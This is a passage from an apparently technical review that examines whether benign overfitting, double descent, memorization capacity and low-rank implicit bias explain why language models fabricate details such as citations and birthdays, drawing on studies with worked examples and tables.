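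When $p = 1$, so that the norm is the sum of absolute weights, benign overfitting can fail altogether. The paper constructs inputs whose coordinates are each plus or minus a constant, and proves that the excess risk is at least $\sigma^2 \log n / 9$ with probability at least one in five. This bound grows with the sample size $n$, whereas Gaussian inputs with the same variances would give a benign fit. The counterexample needs a number of features exponential in $n$, so it shows the danger of relying on Gaussian theory more than it describes a realistic dataset.

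*A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property* (Lecué and Shang, 2023) shows that, for the Euclidean norm, the rates from the Gaussian case also hold for heavy-tailed inputs and noise, where extreme values are much more common.

### The same numbers as noise and as birthdays

Suppose a table has 1,000 rows, each with many features and a label between 1 and 365. The labels are evenly spread and unrelated to the features. The same table could describe instruments or people. If the rows are instruments, they all measure a quantity whose true value is 183, and the labels are their noisy readings. If the rows are people, the labels are their birthdays, numbered from 1 January.

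Gradient descent produces the same weights from both copies because it uses only the numbers. If the fit is benign, its prediction for a new row is close to 183. That is an excellent estimate of a new instrument's true value, but as a new person's birthday it means 2 July, which is wrong about 364 times in 365.

The excess risk is close to zero in both cases because the best possible rule also predicts 183. That rule still has a mean squared error of about 11,100 against the actual labels, a typical miss of 105 days. The theorem's definition of benign excludes this unavoidable error, so a benign fit can still give the wrong birthday for almost everyone outside the training data.

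A model that reproduces an instrument's faulty reading from its training rows repeats an error, but one that reproduces a person's birthday from those rows gets the fact right. The theorem doesn't capture this difference because it averages over new cases.

Repeated rows would distinguish a table of instrument readings from a table of birthdays. A second reading from the same instrument would probably differ from the first, but a second record of the same person would show the same birthday. Noise and arbitrary facts are therefore fully equivalent only for facts that appear once in the training data.

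One might object that a birthday isn't noise at all if the features identify the person. The result for strangers is the same on that description. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, analysed the minimum-norm fit when feature $j$ is active in a fraction $p_j$ of cases, which is also its variance, and has true weight $\beta_j$. Their bound on the test error includes the term

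$$\sum_{j \text{ never seen}} p_j \beta_j^2$$

Such features keep a weight of zero, as the new economist's private feature did, so the model misses everything they contribute. If each person has a private feature that carries their birthday, a stranger's birthday is part of this sum, and the error counted as noise in the other description is counted here as unlearned signal.

Whether the fit is benign or tempered also matters little for a perfectly arbitrary fact. A tempered method, such as copying the label of the most similar training example, would give a stranger someone else's birthday. The typical error would rise from 105 days to 149, but the chance of naming the right day would still be about 1 in 365. The type of fit matters more for the predictable parts of an answer, such as the journals in which development economists publish, because a tempered fit lets individual exceptions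 distort them.

### Signal absorption

The minor features that absorb noise can absorb real patterns too. Dar and colleagues describe this as signal absorption. With $p$ independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the expected errors from noise and from lost signal are

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n}{p-n-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|w^*\|^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{p}\right)$$

With 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, fitting the noise adds error equal to 11% of the noise variance, but the error from lost signal is 90% of what it would be for a model that always predicts zero. With 100,000 features, the figures are 1% and 99%.

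Their illustration samples a cosine wave at 12 evenly spaced points and fits it using 48 cosines as features. Four of these, including the true wave, match all 12 samples, with a change of sign where needed. The minimum-norm fit gives each of the four a quarter of the weight. The resulting curve passes through every sample but is badly wrong between them, because the true wave has only a quarter of its original amplitude and the other three cosines make up the rest.

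A pattern is not absorbed if it lies along high-variance directions in the data. Lecué and Shang proved that benign overfitting depends on both the variances and how the true weights align with the directions of the data.

If each economist has 50 private features instead of one, and everyone in a group of $n$ economists has published in the journal, the minimum-norm score of a new member is $n/(n+50)$. The score is above 0.99 for a group of 10,000 and about 0.06 for a group of three, although the rule is equally true in both. Answers about unfamiliar people should therefore lean towards the habits of large groups, even where a small group has reliable habits of its own.

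But a score of 0.06 is still positive, and a classifier uses only the sign. Dar and colleagues review settings in which the classification error goes to zero while the regression error stays as high as if the model had predicted zero everywhere. This happens as long as the signal shrinks more slowly than the disturbance from the noise. An absorbed pattern can therefore still determine which answer scores highest.

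### Why rare examples are worth memorizing

Benign overfitting shows that memorizing odd labels can be harmless. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that it can be necessary for accuracy. In Feldman's definition, an algorithm memorizes a label to the extent that including the example in training raises the probability that the model predicts that label. If a model reproduces a birthday after training on it and would otherwise guess at random, the increase is 364/365.

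In long-tailed data, a few kinds of case are common and very many are rare, so some kinds will appear exactly once in a training set of $n$ examples. Memorizing such an example improves the answers to all later cases of its kind if that kind makes up about $1/n$ of all cases, but gains nothing if the example is an outlier that will practically never recur. One example isn't enough to tell which it is. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, makes the same point about mislabelled samples, which during training are "statistically indistinguishable" from useful examples of rare groups.

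Feldman turned this into an inequality:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{once-seen examples that the model gets wrong}]$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the average frequency, among future cases, of an item that appeared once in training. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 items whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples appear once, and failing to fit one of them lowers accuracy by at least $0.47/n$. An algorithm that doesn't memorize them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible algorithm.

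When labels are somewhat noisy, memorizing a recorded label still helps as long as it is the most likely one, though less than it would without the noise. If many similar examples point to a different label, fitting the odd one is unnecessary and may do harm.

An accurate model should therefore store each of the economist's four real papers, even if its training data mentioned each only once. Storing them does not help it answer a question about a fifth. Zhou and colleagues did find that memorized items can help with unseen combinations. They trained networks to add up the digits in three images, and a network that processed each image separately gave accurate sums for combinations absent from training. This worked because the digits determine their sum. No similar rule determines which authors, topics and journals go together, so a model can memorize each of them correctly and still combine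 them into a false citation.

It is less certain how far Feldman's theory applies to language models. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether such results extend to more typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical check of the theory on language tasks. It notes that researchers had already used the theory to explain hallucinations in machine translation, but had assumed without testing that it held there.

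### From squared error to text

The main objection to applying this to chatbots is that predicting a number with squared error is very different from writing text. A regression model predicts 2 July as the birthday of everyone it has no information about, while DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person. Bartlett and colleagues say their theorem doesn't directly apply even to very wide networks that behave almost like linear models, because it assumes the inputs have independent components. Language models also often finish training well short of fitting their pretraining text exactly.

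The argument about birthdays doesn't depend on squared error. Under cross-entropy, the best possible prediction for a stranger's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of $\log 365$, or about 5.9. A model that achieves this has no excess loss, but a date sampled from its predictions is still false 364 times in 365. Any objective that measures average performance against the best achievable has the same gap between optimal performance and true output.

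Like Kalai and colleagues' derivation, this reply supports premise 4 but not premises 1 and 2. Research on benign overfitting adds a proof, for linear models, that one set of weights can reproduce thousands of individual exceptions exactly and still give almost the same answers on new inputs as a model trained without those exceptions.

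## Double descent and whether language models are overparameterized

Benign overfitting usually requires far more features than training examples. Under Premise 1, language models are in a similar position, with more capacity than they need to fit their data. The theory predicts much higher error on new cases for a model that can only just fit its data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) named the pattern double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training example.

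In their clearest experiment, they fitted a linear model on randomly generated features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and kept adding features. At 10,000 features, the model fitted every training image but was useless on new ones. As they added more, it improved again and eventually beat the best of the smaller models.

### Why a barely possible fit goes wrong

Two training examples, both economists, are enough to produce the peak. The first has published in a certain journal (label +1) and the second has not (−1). Both have the feature "economist", but they differ slightly in a second feature, the fraction of their work on banking, which is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

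With only the shared feature, no exact fit exists, and the best weight is 0. Adding the banking share allows only one exact fit, with a shared weight of 1 and a banking weight of −20, which turns a difference of 0.1 into a difference of 2. A new economist who writes only about banking then scores −19. If each of the two original economists also has a private feature, many exact fits exist, and the one with the smallest weights uses the private features to produce nearly all of the difference.

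| Features | Exact fits | Smallest singular value | Norm of the weights | Score of the banking economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | None | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared, banking | One | 0.07 | 20 | −19 |
| Shared, banking, two private | Infinitely many | 1.00 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

The singular values of the feature matrix $X$ are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. If the smallest is 0.07, fitting the part of the labels that lies along that direction takes weights about 14 times as large as that part. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that adding features never raises the smallest singular value while there are fewer features than examples, and never lowers it after that. The smallest singular value is therefore lowest at the threshold, where the numbers of features and examples are equal, and an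 exact fit magnifies noise the most there.

For 1,000 examples, Dar and colleagues' formula gives an error from noise of 11% of the noise variance with 10,000 features, 10 times the noise variance with 1,100 features, and 111 times with 1,010. A penalty on large weights can flatten this peak by limiting how much the weights grow.

### From linear models to deep networks

The peak was observed before it was named. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to experiments by Vallet and colleagues in 1989, which varied the number of examples instead of the number of features. Opper and colleagues proved a version in 1990, and Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000. Belkin and colleagues extended the pattern to random forests and small neural networks. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) points out that the second descent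 in Belkin and colleagues' neural-network curve for handwritten digits begins exactly where they changed how they initialized the networks, so the curve may be partly an artifact. The paper still found double descent on small photographs when it used the same initialization method throughout.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed the effect in larger networks, including transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure $T$ can fit almost perfectly:

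$$\text{EMC}(T) = \max\{n : \mathbb{E}[\text{training error on } n \text{ examples}] \le \varepsilon\}$$

*Deep Double Descent* defines effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples a training procedure can fit with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$, which it sets to 0.1. Test error can peak when this number is close to the size of the training set. Training for longer raises the number, so one network can pass through the peak during a single run. Extra data can also push a model into the peak. Some sizes of translation model did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because they could only just fit the larger set. Label noise made the peaks more pronounced, but some appeared without it.

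*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) examined how confident networks are around the threshold by training them on ten labels assigned at random. As with birthdays, the best possible prediction for a new case spreads its probability evenly, which here gives a loss of $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Averaging many different fits kept the loss near that value. At the peak, a single network trained in the ordinary way had about four times that loss, equivalent to typically giving the correct label a probability of one in 10,000. The overconfidence therefore came largely from relying on one fit.

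*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) studied networks beyond the threshold, using photographs of which 20% were mislabeled. Larger networks confidently gave each training image's training label across a wider region around that image. This is consistent with premise 3, that the chosen fit gives unseen cases an answer of the right kind, although the unseen cases here were slight variations of training images.

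### How much a language model can store

Whether this applies to a language model depends on how its capacity compares with the amount of data it is trained on. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measures capacity in bits. A model that assigns a text probability $p$ can be used to encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model that has memorized a text can compress it well.

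Good compression can also come from general knowledge. A model that can do arithmetic will give the correct value of $2^{100}$ a high probability without having seen it. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compared the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$, which stands for what a model could know about text in general. They estimated what they call unintended memorization of a text $x$ as

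$$\log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\hat\theta}(x),\, p_{\theta}(x)\}}{p_{\theta}(x)}$$

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a text and the trained model needs 60, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of it. If the trained model needs 110, it has memorized none.

Researchers measured how much language models can memorize by training them on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. Models with up to 20 million parameters stored small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds because gradient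 descent may miss better solutions.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. This is double descent as the dataset grows, so the improvement comes when the model has too little capacity to memorize everything. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to share information across texts.

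This is a difficulty for the proposed explanation of fabrication. Premises 2 and 3 depend on shared patterns, such as the ones that make an invented title sound like development economics. If Morris and colleagues are right, a shortage of capacity can produce such patterns, so spare capacity isn't needed to explain them.

### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits. Suppose general knowledge of language leaves 3 bits of uncertainty per token, as when the correct token has a probability of one in eight. To predict every training token with certainty, the model would have to store 45 trillion bits, about 1,500 times its capacity.

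The conclusion doesn't depend much on the figure of 3 bits per token. The corpus would fit in the model only if general knowledge left less than 0.002 bits of uncertainty per token. Even a trillion-parameter model could store only 3.6 trillion bits if the same rate applied, less than a tenth of what this corpus would require. A model trained in roughly one pass over such a corpus therefore does not interpolate it, and in the strict sense it is not overparameterized. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) also says that large language models are in many cases not overparameterized.

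Extrapolating from 20 million parameters to 8 billion is a big step, but some independent evidence supports it. An interpolating model would have a much lower loss on its training text than on new text, so a simple cutoff on the loss would tell the two apart. For a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, this test scored 96% after training on 19 million sequences and 55% after 171 million, where random guessing would score 50%. Morris and colleagues predict chance-level results on average for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 1,900.

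The calculation shows that the text doesn't fit in the model, but most of the 45 trillion bits record how people happened to word things. Whether the facts alone would fit is a separate question about storage limits.

### What language models fit exactly

A model that cannot store its whole corpus may still store parts of it exactly. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more text than it could store, and the texts with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. The model could reproduce one of them, a Japanese sentence in a mostly English dataset, from a single token.

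Repetition also lets a model fit text exactly. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) trained language models on mixtures of fresh and repeated text. When repeats made up 90% of the training data and the repeated text occurred 100 to 10,000 times, the test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. The loss rose while the model was memorizing the repeated text. With 50% repeats, the loss curve had a long plateau instead of a peak.

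Models have even more spare capacity when fine-tuned on small datasets. Ten thousand examples of 100 tokens each contain about 3 million bits at 3 bits per token, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the 8-billion-parameter model can store. Huang and colleagues' experiments with fictitious people, the best direct evidence for the proposal, are of this kind, so premise 1 is plausible for them. Models trained for many epochs on scarce text also have spare capacity. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) uses double descent over model size to compare two kinds of language model trained on limited data.

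The economist's four papers may each appear only a few times in a pretraining corpus, so rare texts matter most for fabricated citations. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies how models in the openly published Pythia family memorize such texts. Eichin and colleagues counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They called memorized sequences "recited" if they had more than five copies in the training data, and "recollected" if they had five or fewer. They compared 32 sequences of each type with equally common sequences that the model had not memorized.

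For each sequence, they estimated how well the parameter changes from training on it matched the changes that would improve the model's prediction of it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, recited sequences in the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 to 0.4, recollected ones about 0.25, and the others about 0.18. Training on other text kept making the model worse at predicting the recited sequences, so they had to be repeated for the model to retain them. On average, it had almost no effect on the recollected ones.

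A recollected sequence thus resembles the private weight in the example of the economists, which fits one person and is unaffected by everyone else's data. But other text didn't interfere with the rare sequences that the model failed to memorize either, so a lack of interference is not enough for memorization. The difference was that training on the recollected sequences helped more. After 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training, the loss on them had separated from the loss on the unmemorized sequences.

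The forgetting was weaker in larger models. These measurements come from simulated updates at saved checkpoints, which leave out the optimizer's momentum. They also concern only exact wording, and a model could give the economist's four titles correctly without being able to reproduce any page that lists them.

### Simple fits without exact fits

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent has little practical relevance. It generally does not appear when researchers plot language-model performance against size. They suggest that regularization, including early stopping, may explain its absence. Another reason, based on the capacity estimate, is that a model trained once on trillions of tokens never gets near the threshold. Belkin and colleagues had already noted that some networks trained on very large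 image collections probably remain on the classical side of the peak.

Wilson's argument is more helpful to the proposal. Wilson accepts double descent and benign overfitting as real but says that decades-old theory explains both. One of the standard results bounds the expected error $R(h)$ of a fitted model $h$ by its training error $\hat R(h)$ and its simplicity. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

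$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $P(h)$ is a weight given to $h$ before seeing the data, larger for simpler models. If $h$ compresses to 10,000 bits and there are a million independent examples, the second term is about 0.06. The number of parameters does not appear, and the training error need not be zero.

A preference for simple fits can therefore matter even in a model that never interpolates. Premise 1 could be weakened to say that many parameter settings reach nearly the same training loss but give different predictions on unseen cases. Wilson also cites evidence that larger language models have a stronger preference for simple output, but doubts that the optimizer is responsible for it. Wilson describes an experiment in which researchers drew network weights at random until they found a set with low training loss. The resulting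 networks were competitive with trained ones on new cases. Simple fits may just be the most numerous, in which case "training selects a simple one" overstates the role of gradient descent.

Grokking is an extreme case of models performing differently despite having the same training error. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* constructs a family of norms for noiseless regression in which only a few features matter. The solution for each norm fits the training data with an error that vanishes as the problem grows. As a setting $\kappa$ passes 1, the error in the recovered weights jumps from zero to the error of a model whose weights are all zero. So even a training loss close to zero may give no information about which solution training has reached.

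The sudden improvement depends on there being a pattern to find. When the true weights have no such sparse structure, the paper shows that fitting exactly does worse than fitting approximately for a range of norms. Grokking is usually studied on modular arithmetic, which follows a rule, unlike birthdays. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed so far, though the grokking paper cites reports of it in image, language and molecular tasks.

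### Would fabrication peak at some model size?

If double descent governed fabrication, the rate of invented details should rise to a peak as models grow and then fall, and more training data should move the peak towards larger models. For 15 trillion tokens at 3 bits each, the capacity estimate puts the threshold, where the peak should occur, at about 12.5 trillion parameters. Finding no peak among much smaller models would therefore be consistent with double descent, but it would mean that the peak cannot explain why those models fabricate.

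Measurements so far show no such peak. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) found that, for a fixed amount of data, larger and longer-trained models tended to hallucinate less. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on programming requests that no correct code could satisfy. The hallucination rate on theoretically impossible tasks fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest, though the largest still invented details for 85% of requests involving certain plausible but nonexistent software packages. A direct test would train models of many sizes on the same small set of facts, long enough for the larger ones to fit it exactly. It would then check whether fabrication about people outside the set is worst at the smallest size that can fit the set exactly.

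## Low-rank bias and the spread of associations to unseen cases

Huang and colleagues use a theorem to support their account of why a fine-tuned model infers both "Raul speaks French" and "Raul codes in Java." The theorem is the most direct derivation so far of a model's false statement from implicit regularization, in this case a preference for weight matrices of low or approximately low rank.

### People, cities and languages

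In their task, everyone who lives in a given city speaks the same language. The training data give every person's city, but for each city they give the language of only $m_{\text{train}}$ people and omit it for the other $m_{\text{test}}$. After training, the experimenter asks which language one of the people whose language was omitted speaks.

The model is a transformer reduced to a single attention layer. Attention is the operation with which a transformer combines information from different tokens in its input. Here the input consists of a person $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "lives in" or "speaks", and for the main theorem Huang and colleagues fix the attention so that both count equally. The score of an answer $a$ is then the sum of two entries in a weight matrix $W$:

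$$\text{score}(a \mid s, r) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)$$

The economists in the earlier example shared an input feature, but nothing in this task's input marks two people as neighbours. Each person has only their own column of weights, and the city appears only as an answer. No training sentence favours French over any other language in Raul's column, so if the model favours French, the preference must come from how training selects among the exact fits.

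### Training two matrices or their product

In a real transformer, $W = W_O W_V^\top$, where the value matrix $W_V$ turns each token into a list of numbers and the output matrix $W_O$ turns such lists into scores. Theorists often simplify the analysis by training $W$ directly. Both versions can represent any $W$ if the lists are long enough, but gradient descent reaches different solutions when it trains $W$ directly than when it trains the two matrices.

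If it trains $W$ directly, it favours a small Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean norm applied to all the entries of a matrix. If it trains the two factors separately, it favours factors with small entries, and that amounts to a small nuclear norm of the product:

$$\min_{W_O W_V^\top = W} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|W_O\|_F^2 + \|W_V\|_F^2\right) = \|W\|_*$$

The nuclear norm $\|W\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $W$, while the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The formula is easiest to see with single numbers. If a positive number $w$ is written as $uv$, then $u^2 + v^2$ is smallest when $u$ and $v$ both equal $\sqrt{w}$. Half the sum of squares is then $w$, whereas a squared penalty on $w$ itself would be $w^2$. Penalizing the nuclear norm instead of the Frobenius norm therefore favors a few large singular values over many moderate ones.

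In both versions, the correct answer to every training question must outscore every other answer by a margin of at least 1. This is the maximum-margin condition from the theory of cross-entropy training.

Suppose four people live in Paris, and the training data say only of the first that she speaks French. The part of $W$ that matters has one column per person, a row for how strongly the weights favour Paris over other cities, and a row for how strongly they favour French over other languages:

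$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & g & g & g \end{pmatrix}$$

The training data require at least 1 in the five cells that contain a 1, and leave $g$ free.

| Value of $g$ | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 2.91 |
| 0.58 | 2.45 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when the three unknown cells are zero, but the nuclear norm is smallest at $g = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. Raising $g$ from 0 to that value makes the two rows more alike, so the smaller singular value falls from 0.84 to 0.30 while the larger one rises only from 2.07 to 2.43. The nuclear norm is the sum of these two values, so it is lower when the French row partly copies the Paris row than when the one known French speaker is stored as an exception.

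For the general case, Huang and colleagues proved that when the two matrices are trained separately, the correct language leads every other answer for a person whose language never appeared by at least

$$\min\left(\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\; 1\right)$$

When $W$ is trained directly, the language's lead over every other language is exactly 0. With one known speaker and three unknown ones, the bound for separate training is 0.58, as in the table. This bound depends only on the ratio of known to unknown speakers and never reaches zero. With one known speaker among 100 residents, the lead is still about 0.1.

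Cross-entropy training then increases the lead because the weights keep growing. By the time the answers in the training data lead by 10, French leads by at least 5.8 for the other three Parisians, making it more than 300 times as probable as any other language. The theorem doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the same arithmetic applies to Java if the second relation is "codes in" and the training data link Paris with Java.

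Huang and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They trained both versions on 80 people and 20 pairs of answers, with the second answer known for one person in four. In a small example of premise 1, both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices also answered the unseen questions correctly.

In the version that failed, the weights for "speaks" still favour languages over cities, because the training data pair that relation with languages, but all the languages get the same probability. Huang and colleagues proved that this also happens when the attention is trainable, provided all the answers start with equal weights. A model can therefore get the right kind of answer without a low-rank preference. The nuclear norm adds a preference for one answer of that kind over the others.

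### The same test on five language models

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about 100 fictitious people. The people formed five groups of 20, and each group had its own pair of facts. The researchers trained the models on the first fact for everyone but on the second for only four people per group, then tested them on the second fact for the other 16.

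One set used real pairs, such as Paris and French. The other sets were invented. One matched cities with the wrong languages, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin, and the rest linked countries of birth with programming languages, professions with disliked colours, and sports with music.

The model ranks ten candidate answers, the five possible first facts and the five possible second facts, and the measure is the average rank of the answer that the pairing implies, with 0 as the top rank. A model that ordered the candidates at random would average 4.5. A model that had learned only that "codes in" is followed by a programming language, but not which one, would average 2.0, so an average must be below 2.0 to support the claim that a specific association has spread.

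| Model | City and true language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

True associations carried over almost perfectly, but the results for invented ones are mixed. Ten of the 20 cells are below 1, which is clear evidence of spread from only four examples per group. Three are close to 2.0, so those models had learned little beyond what kind of answer to give. Qwen did worse than 2.0 on two pairings. Its average for cities and wrong languages was 4.55, so it sometimes ranked cities above the implied language, although its three runs differed widely.

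These figures also somewhat overstate how well the models did. For each model and pairing, Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates and reported the one with the best rank on the test questions. Even a model that had learned no association would tend to score below 2.0 after such a selection.

A larger test used 500 real people from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. Huang and colleagues randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports and gave the sport for half of the people. With 20 candidates, random ordering would give an average rank of 9.5, or 4.5 if only candidates of the right kind were ordered. The five models' average ranks were between 0.68 and 3.30, all better than the stricter baseline, but Llama's result varied so much between runs that it is weak evidence.

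### A pattern in the data or an invented detail

Arguably, the models in this experiment made no mistake. In each group in the training data, the four people whose programming language was given all used the same one. A careful statistician with no other information would also guess that the fifth person used it. The experiment even counts that guess as correct, since a low rank means that the model learned the rule the experimenters used to build the data. "Raul codes in Java" is a hallucination only because readers know that cities don't determine programming languages, which can't be learned from the training sentences.

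The objection is stronger for an invented citation. The mechanism can account for the predictable parts, such as the journal, because the link between a field and its journals is a pattern of this type. But it has no title to copy, because development economists don't all share one the way everyone in Paris shared French.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, applies the same nuclear-norm theorem to facts that share no pattern, such as who is married to whom. A model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" often cannot say who Bob's wife is. The paper proves that, after training on sentences in one direction only, the one-layer model gives all the candidate wives exactly the same score, so the low-rank preference does not favor any of them. If such a model names a wife anyway, the choice comes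 from sampling, as with DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at a birthday.

Adding sentences that contain no new facts, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", could change this. In the theory, these sentences give the correct wife a positive lead. In practice, they raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on reversed questions from about zero to about 50%. They also taught it a false shortcut. Early in training, the model answered nearly every question about Bob's wife with "Bob", because the answer in the added sentence was the name that had already appeared. The answer was of the right kind, a name, but the model produced it by extending a simple pattern to a case where it doesn't hold.

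Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the answer, falling from nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers to 10% when they were three tokens long. The theorems treat every answer as a single token. A paper's title is far longer than three tokens, so results on single-token answers may overstate how readily a title would spread from one person to another.

### From one linear layer to a real model

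The theorem covers one layer with no non-linear steps. For separately trained matrices, it guarantees only that the direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. Huang and colleagues conjecture that training reaches the true minimum, which other researchers have proved for tasks with two possible answers. The nuclear norm may also not be the right description of the bias. In Razin and Cohen's four-cell table, training moved towards low rank while every norm grew. A preference for the lowest possible rank would raise $g$ to 1 in the Paris example, making the spread stronger.

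The optimizer is a more practical concern because the theorem assumes gradient descent with small steps, but the language-model experiments used AdamW. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Adam's own bias can differ from that of gradient descent, at least in linear models. Weight decay, however, is an explicit penalty that favours a small nuclear norm whenever a model stores a matrix as the product of two factors.

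Ma and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty. Accuracy on reversed questions was 12% at a setting of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Part of the low-rank preference in real models may therefore come from a penalty that developers add. That part would be explicit rather than implicit regularization, but it would still produce the same false inferences.

### Associations left over from pretraining

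Fine-tuning can also spread a false association that the new data don't contain. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, studied pairs of related prompts, such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". They replaced X with about 10,000 different words and recorded Llama 3 models' scores for cities and countries. They fitted a linear map from the city scores to the country scores on half of the words and tested it on the other half. The predicted and actual country scores had a correlation of 0.89.

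The map's weights show which country is most strongly linked to each city. Shanghai's largest weight is on China, but Indianapolis's is on India, apparently because the names look alike.

These weights helped predict what a 3-billion-parameter model would do with new facts. After Peng and colleagues trained the model on a statement that someone lives in a certain city, it gave the matching country 53.7% of the time, against 0.78% for a random guess. For chief executives and their companies, the figure was 4.3%, against 1% for a random guess. When the statement placed a person in Indianapolis, the model gave the country as India. The fine-tuning data didn't link Indianapolis to India, so the objection that the model had only inferred a consistent pattern doesn't apply here.

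A strong correlation did not guarantee a correct inference. The scores for "X+1=" and "X+2=" correlated at 0.93, yet learning the answer to the first sum never led the model to the correct answer to the second, and it tended to repeat the same number.

Peng and colleagues also replaced the inner layers of a Llama model with an average over the input words and one small network, but kept its pretrained word representations. They trained this simplified model on pairs of statements about the same person's city and country. When the model then learned a new fact about a person's city, it predicted the right country 97.7% of the time. After they shuffled the countries, so that Shanghai went with Japan and Tokyo with France, the figure dropped to 22.7%, although the shuffled pairing was just as consistent as the true one.

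In Huang and colleagues' theory, every word is equally distant from every other, so true and shuffled pairings should spread equally well. The table in their paper doesn't fit that prediction either, since all five models did better on true languages than on wrong ones. What a model learned in pretraining clearly affects which associations spread. Peng and colleagues' results thus support premise 3, but they provide little evidence on whether gradient descent's preference among exact fits is the cause.

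### Correct symbols in meaningless sequences

Image generators make a similar error. A road sign in a generated picture may have perfectly drawn letters that spell nothing. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reproduced this error in small experiments in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains.

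In one experiment, every training image showed a row of brackets with an even number of left brackets and an even number of right ones. Drawing each bracket at random would satisfy this rule half the time. The model soon drew clear brackets, but with eight per row, 25% of its images still broke the rule at the end of training. With 16 per row, it followed the rule no more often than chance.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained models on images of four handwritten digits, in which the two digits in the top row had the same sum as the two in the bottom row. They held back 200 of the 670 valid combinations. A transformer-based model eventually followed this rule in about 90% of the images it generated, and another common type of network did so in 20.6%. The held-back combinations made up less than 0.5% of either model's output. Almost all the correct images used combinations from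 the training set, so the models had memorized examples without learning the rule.

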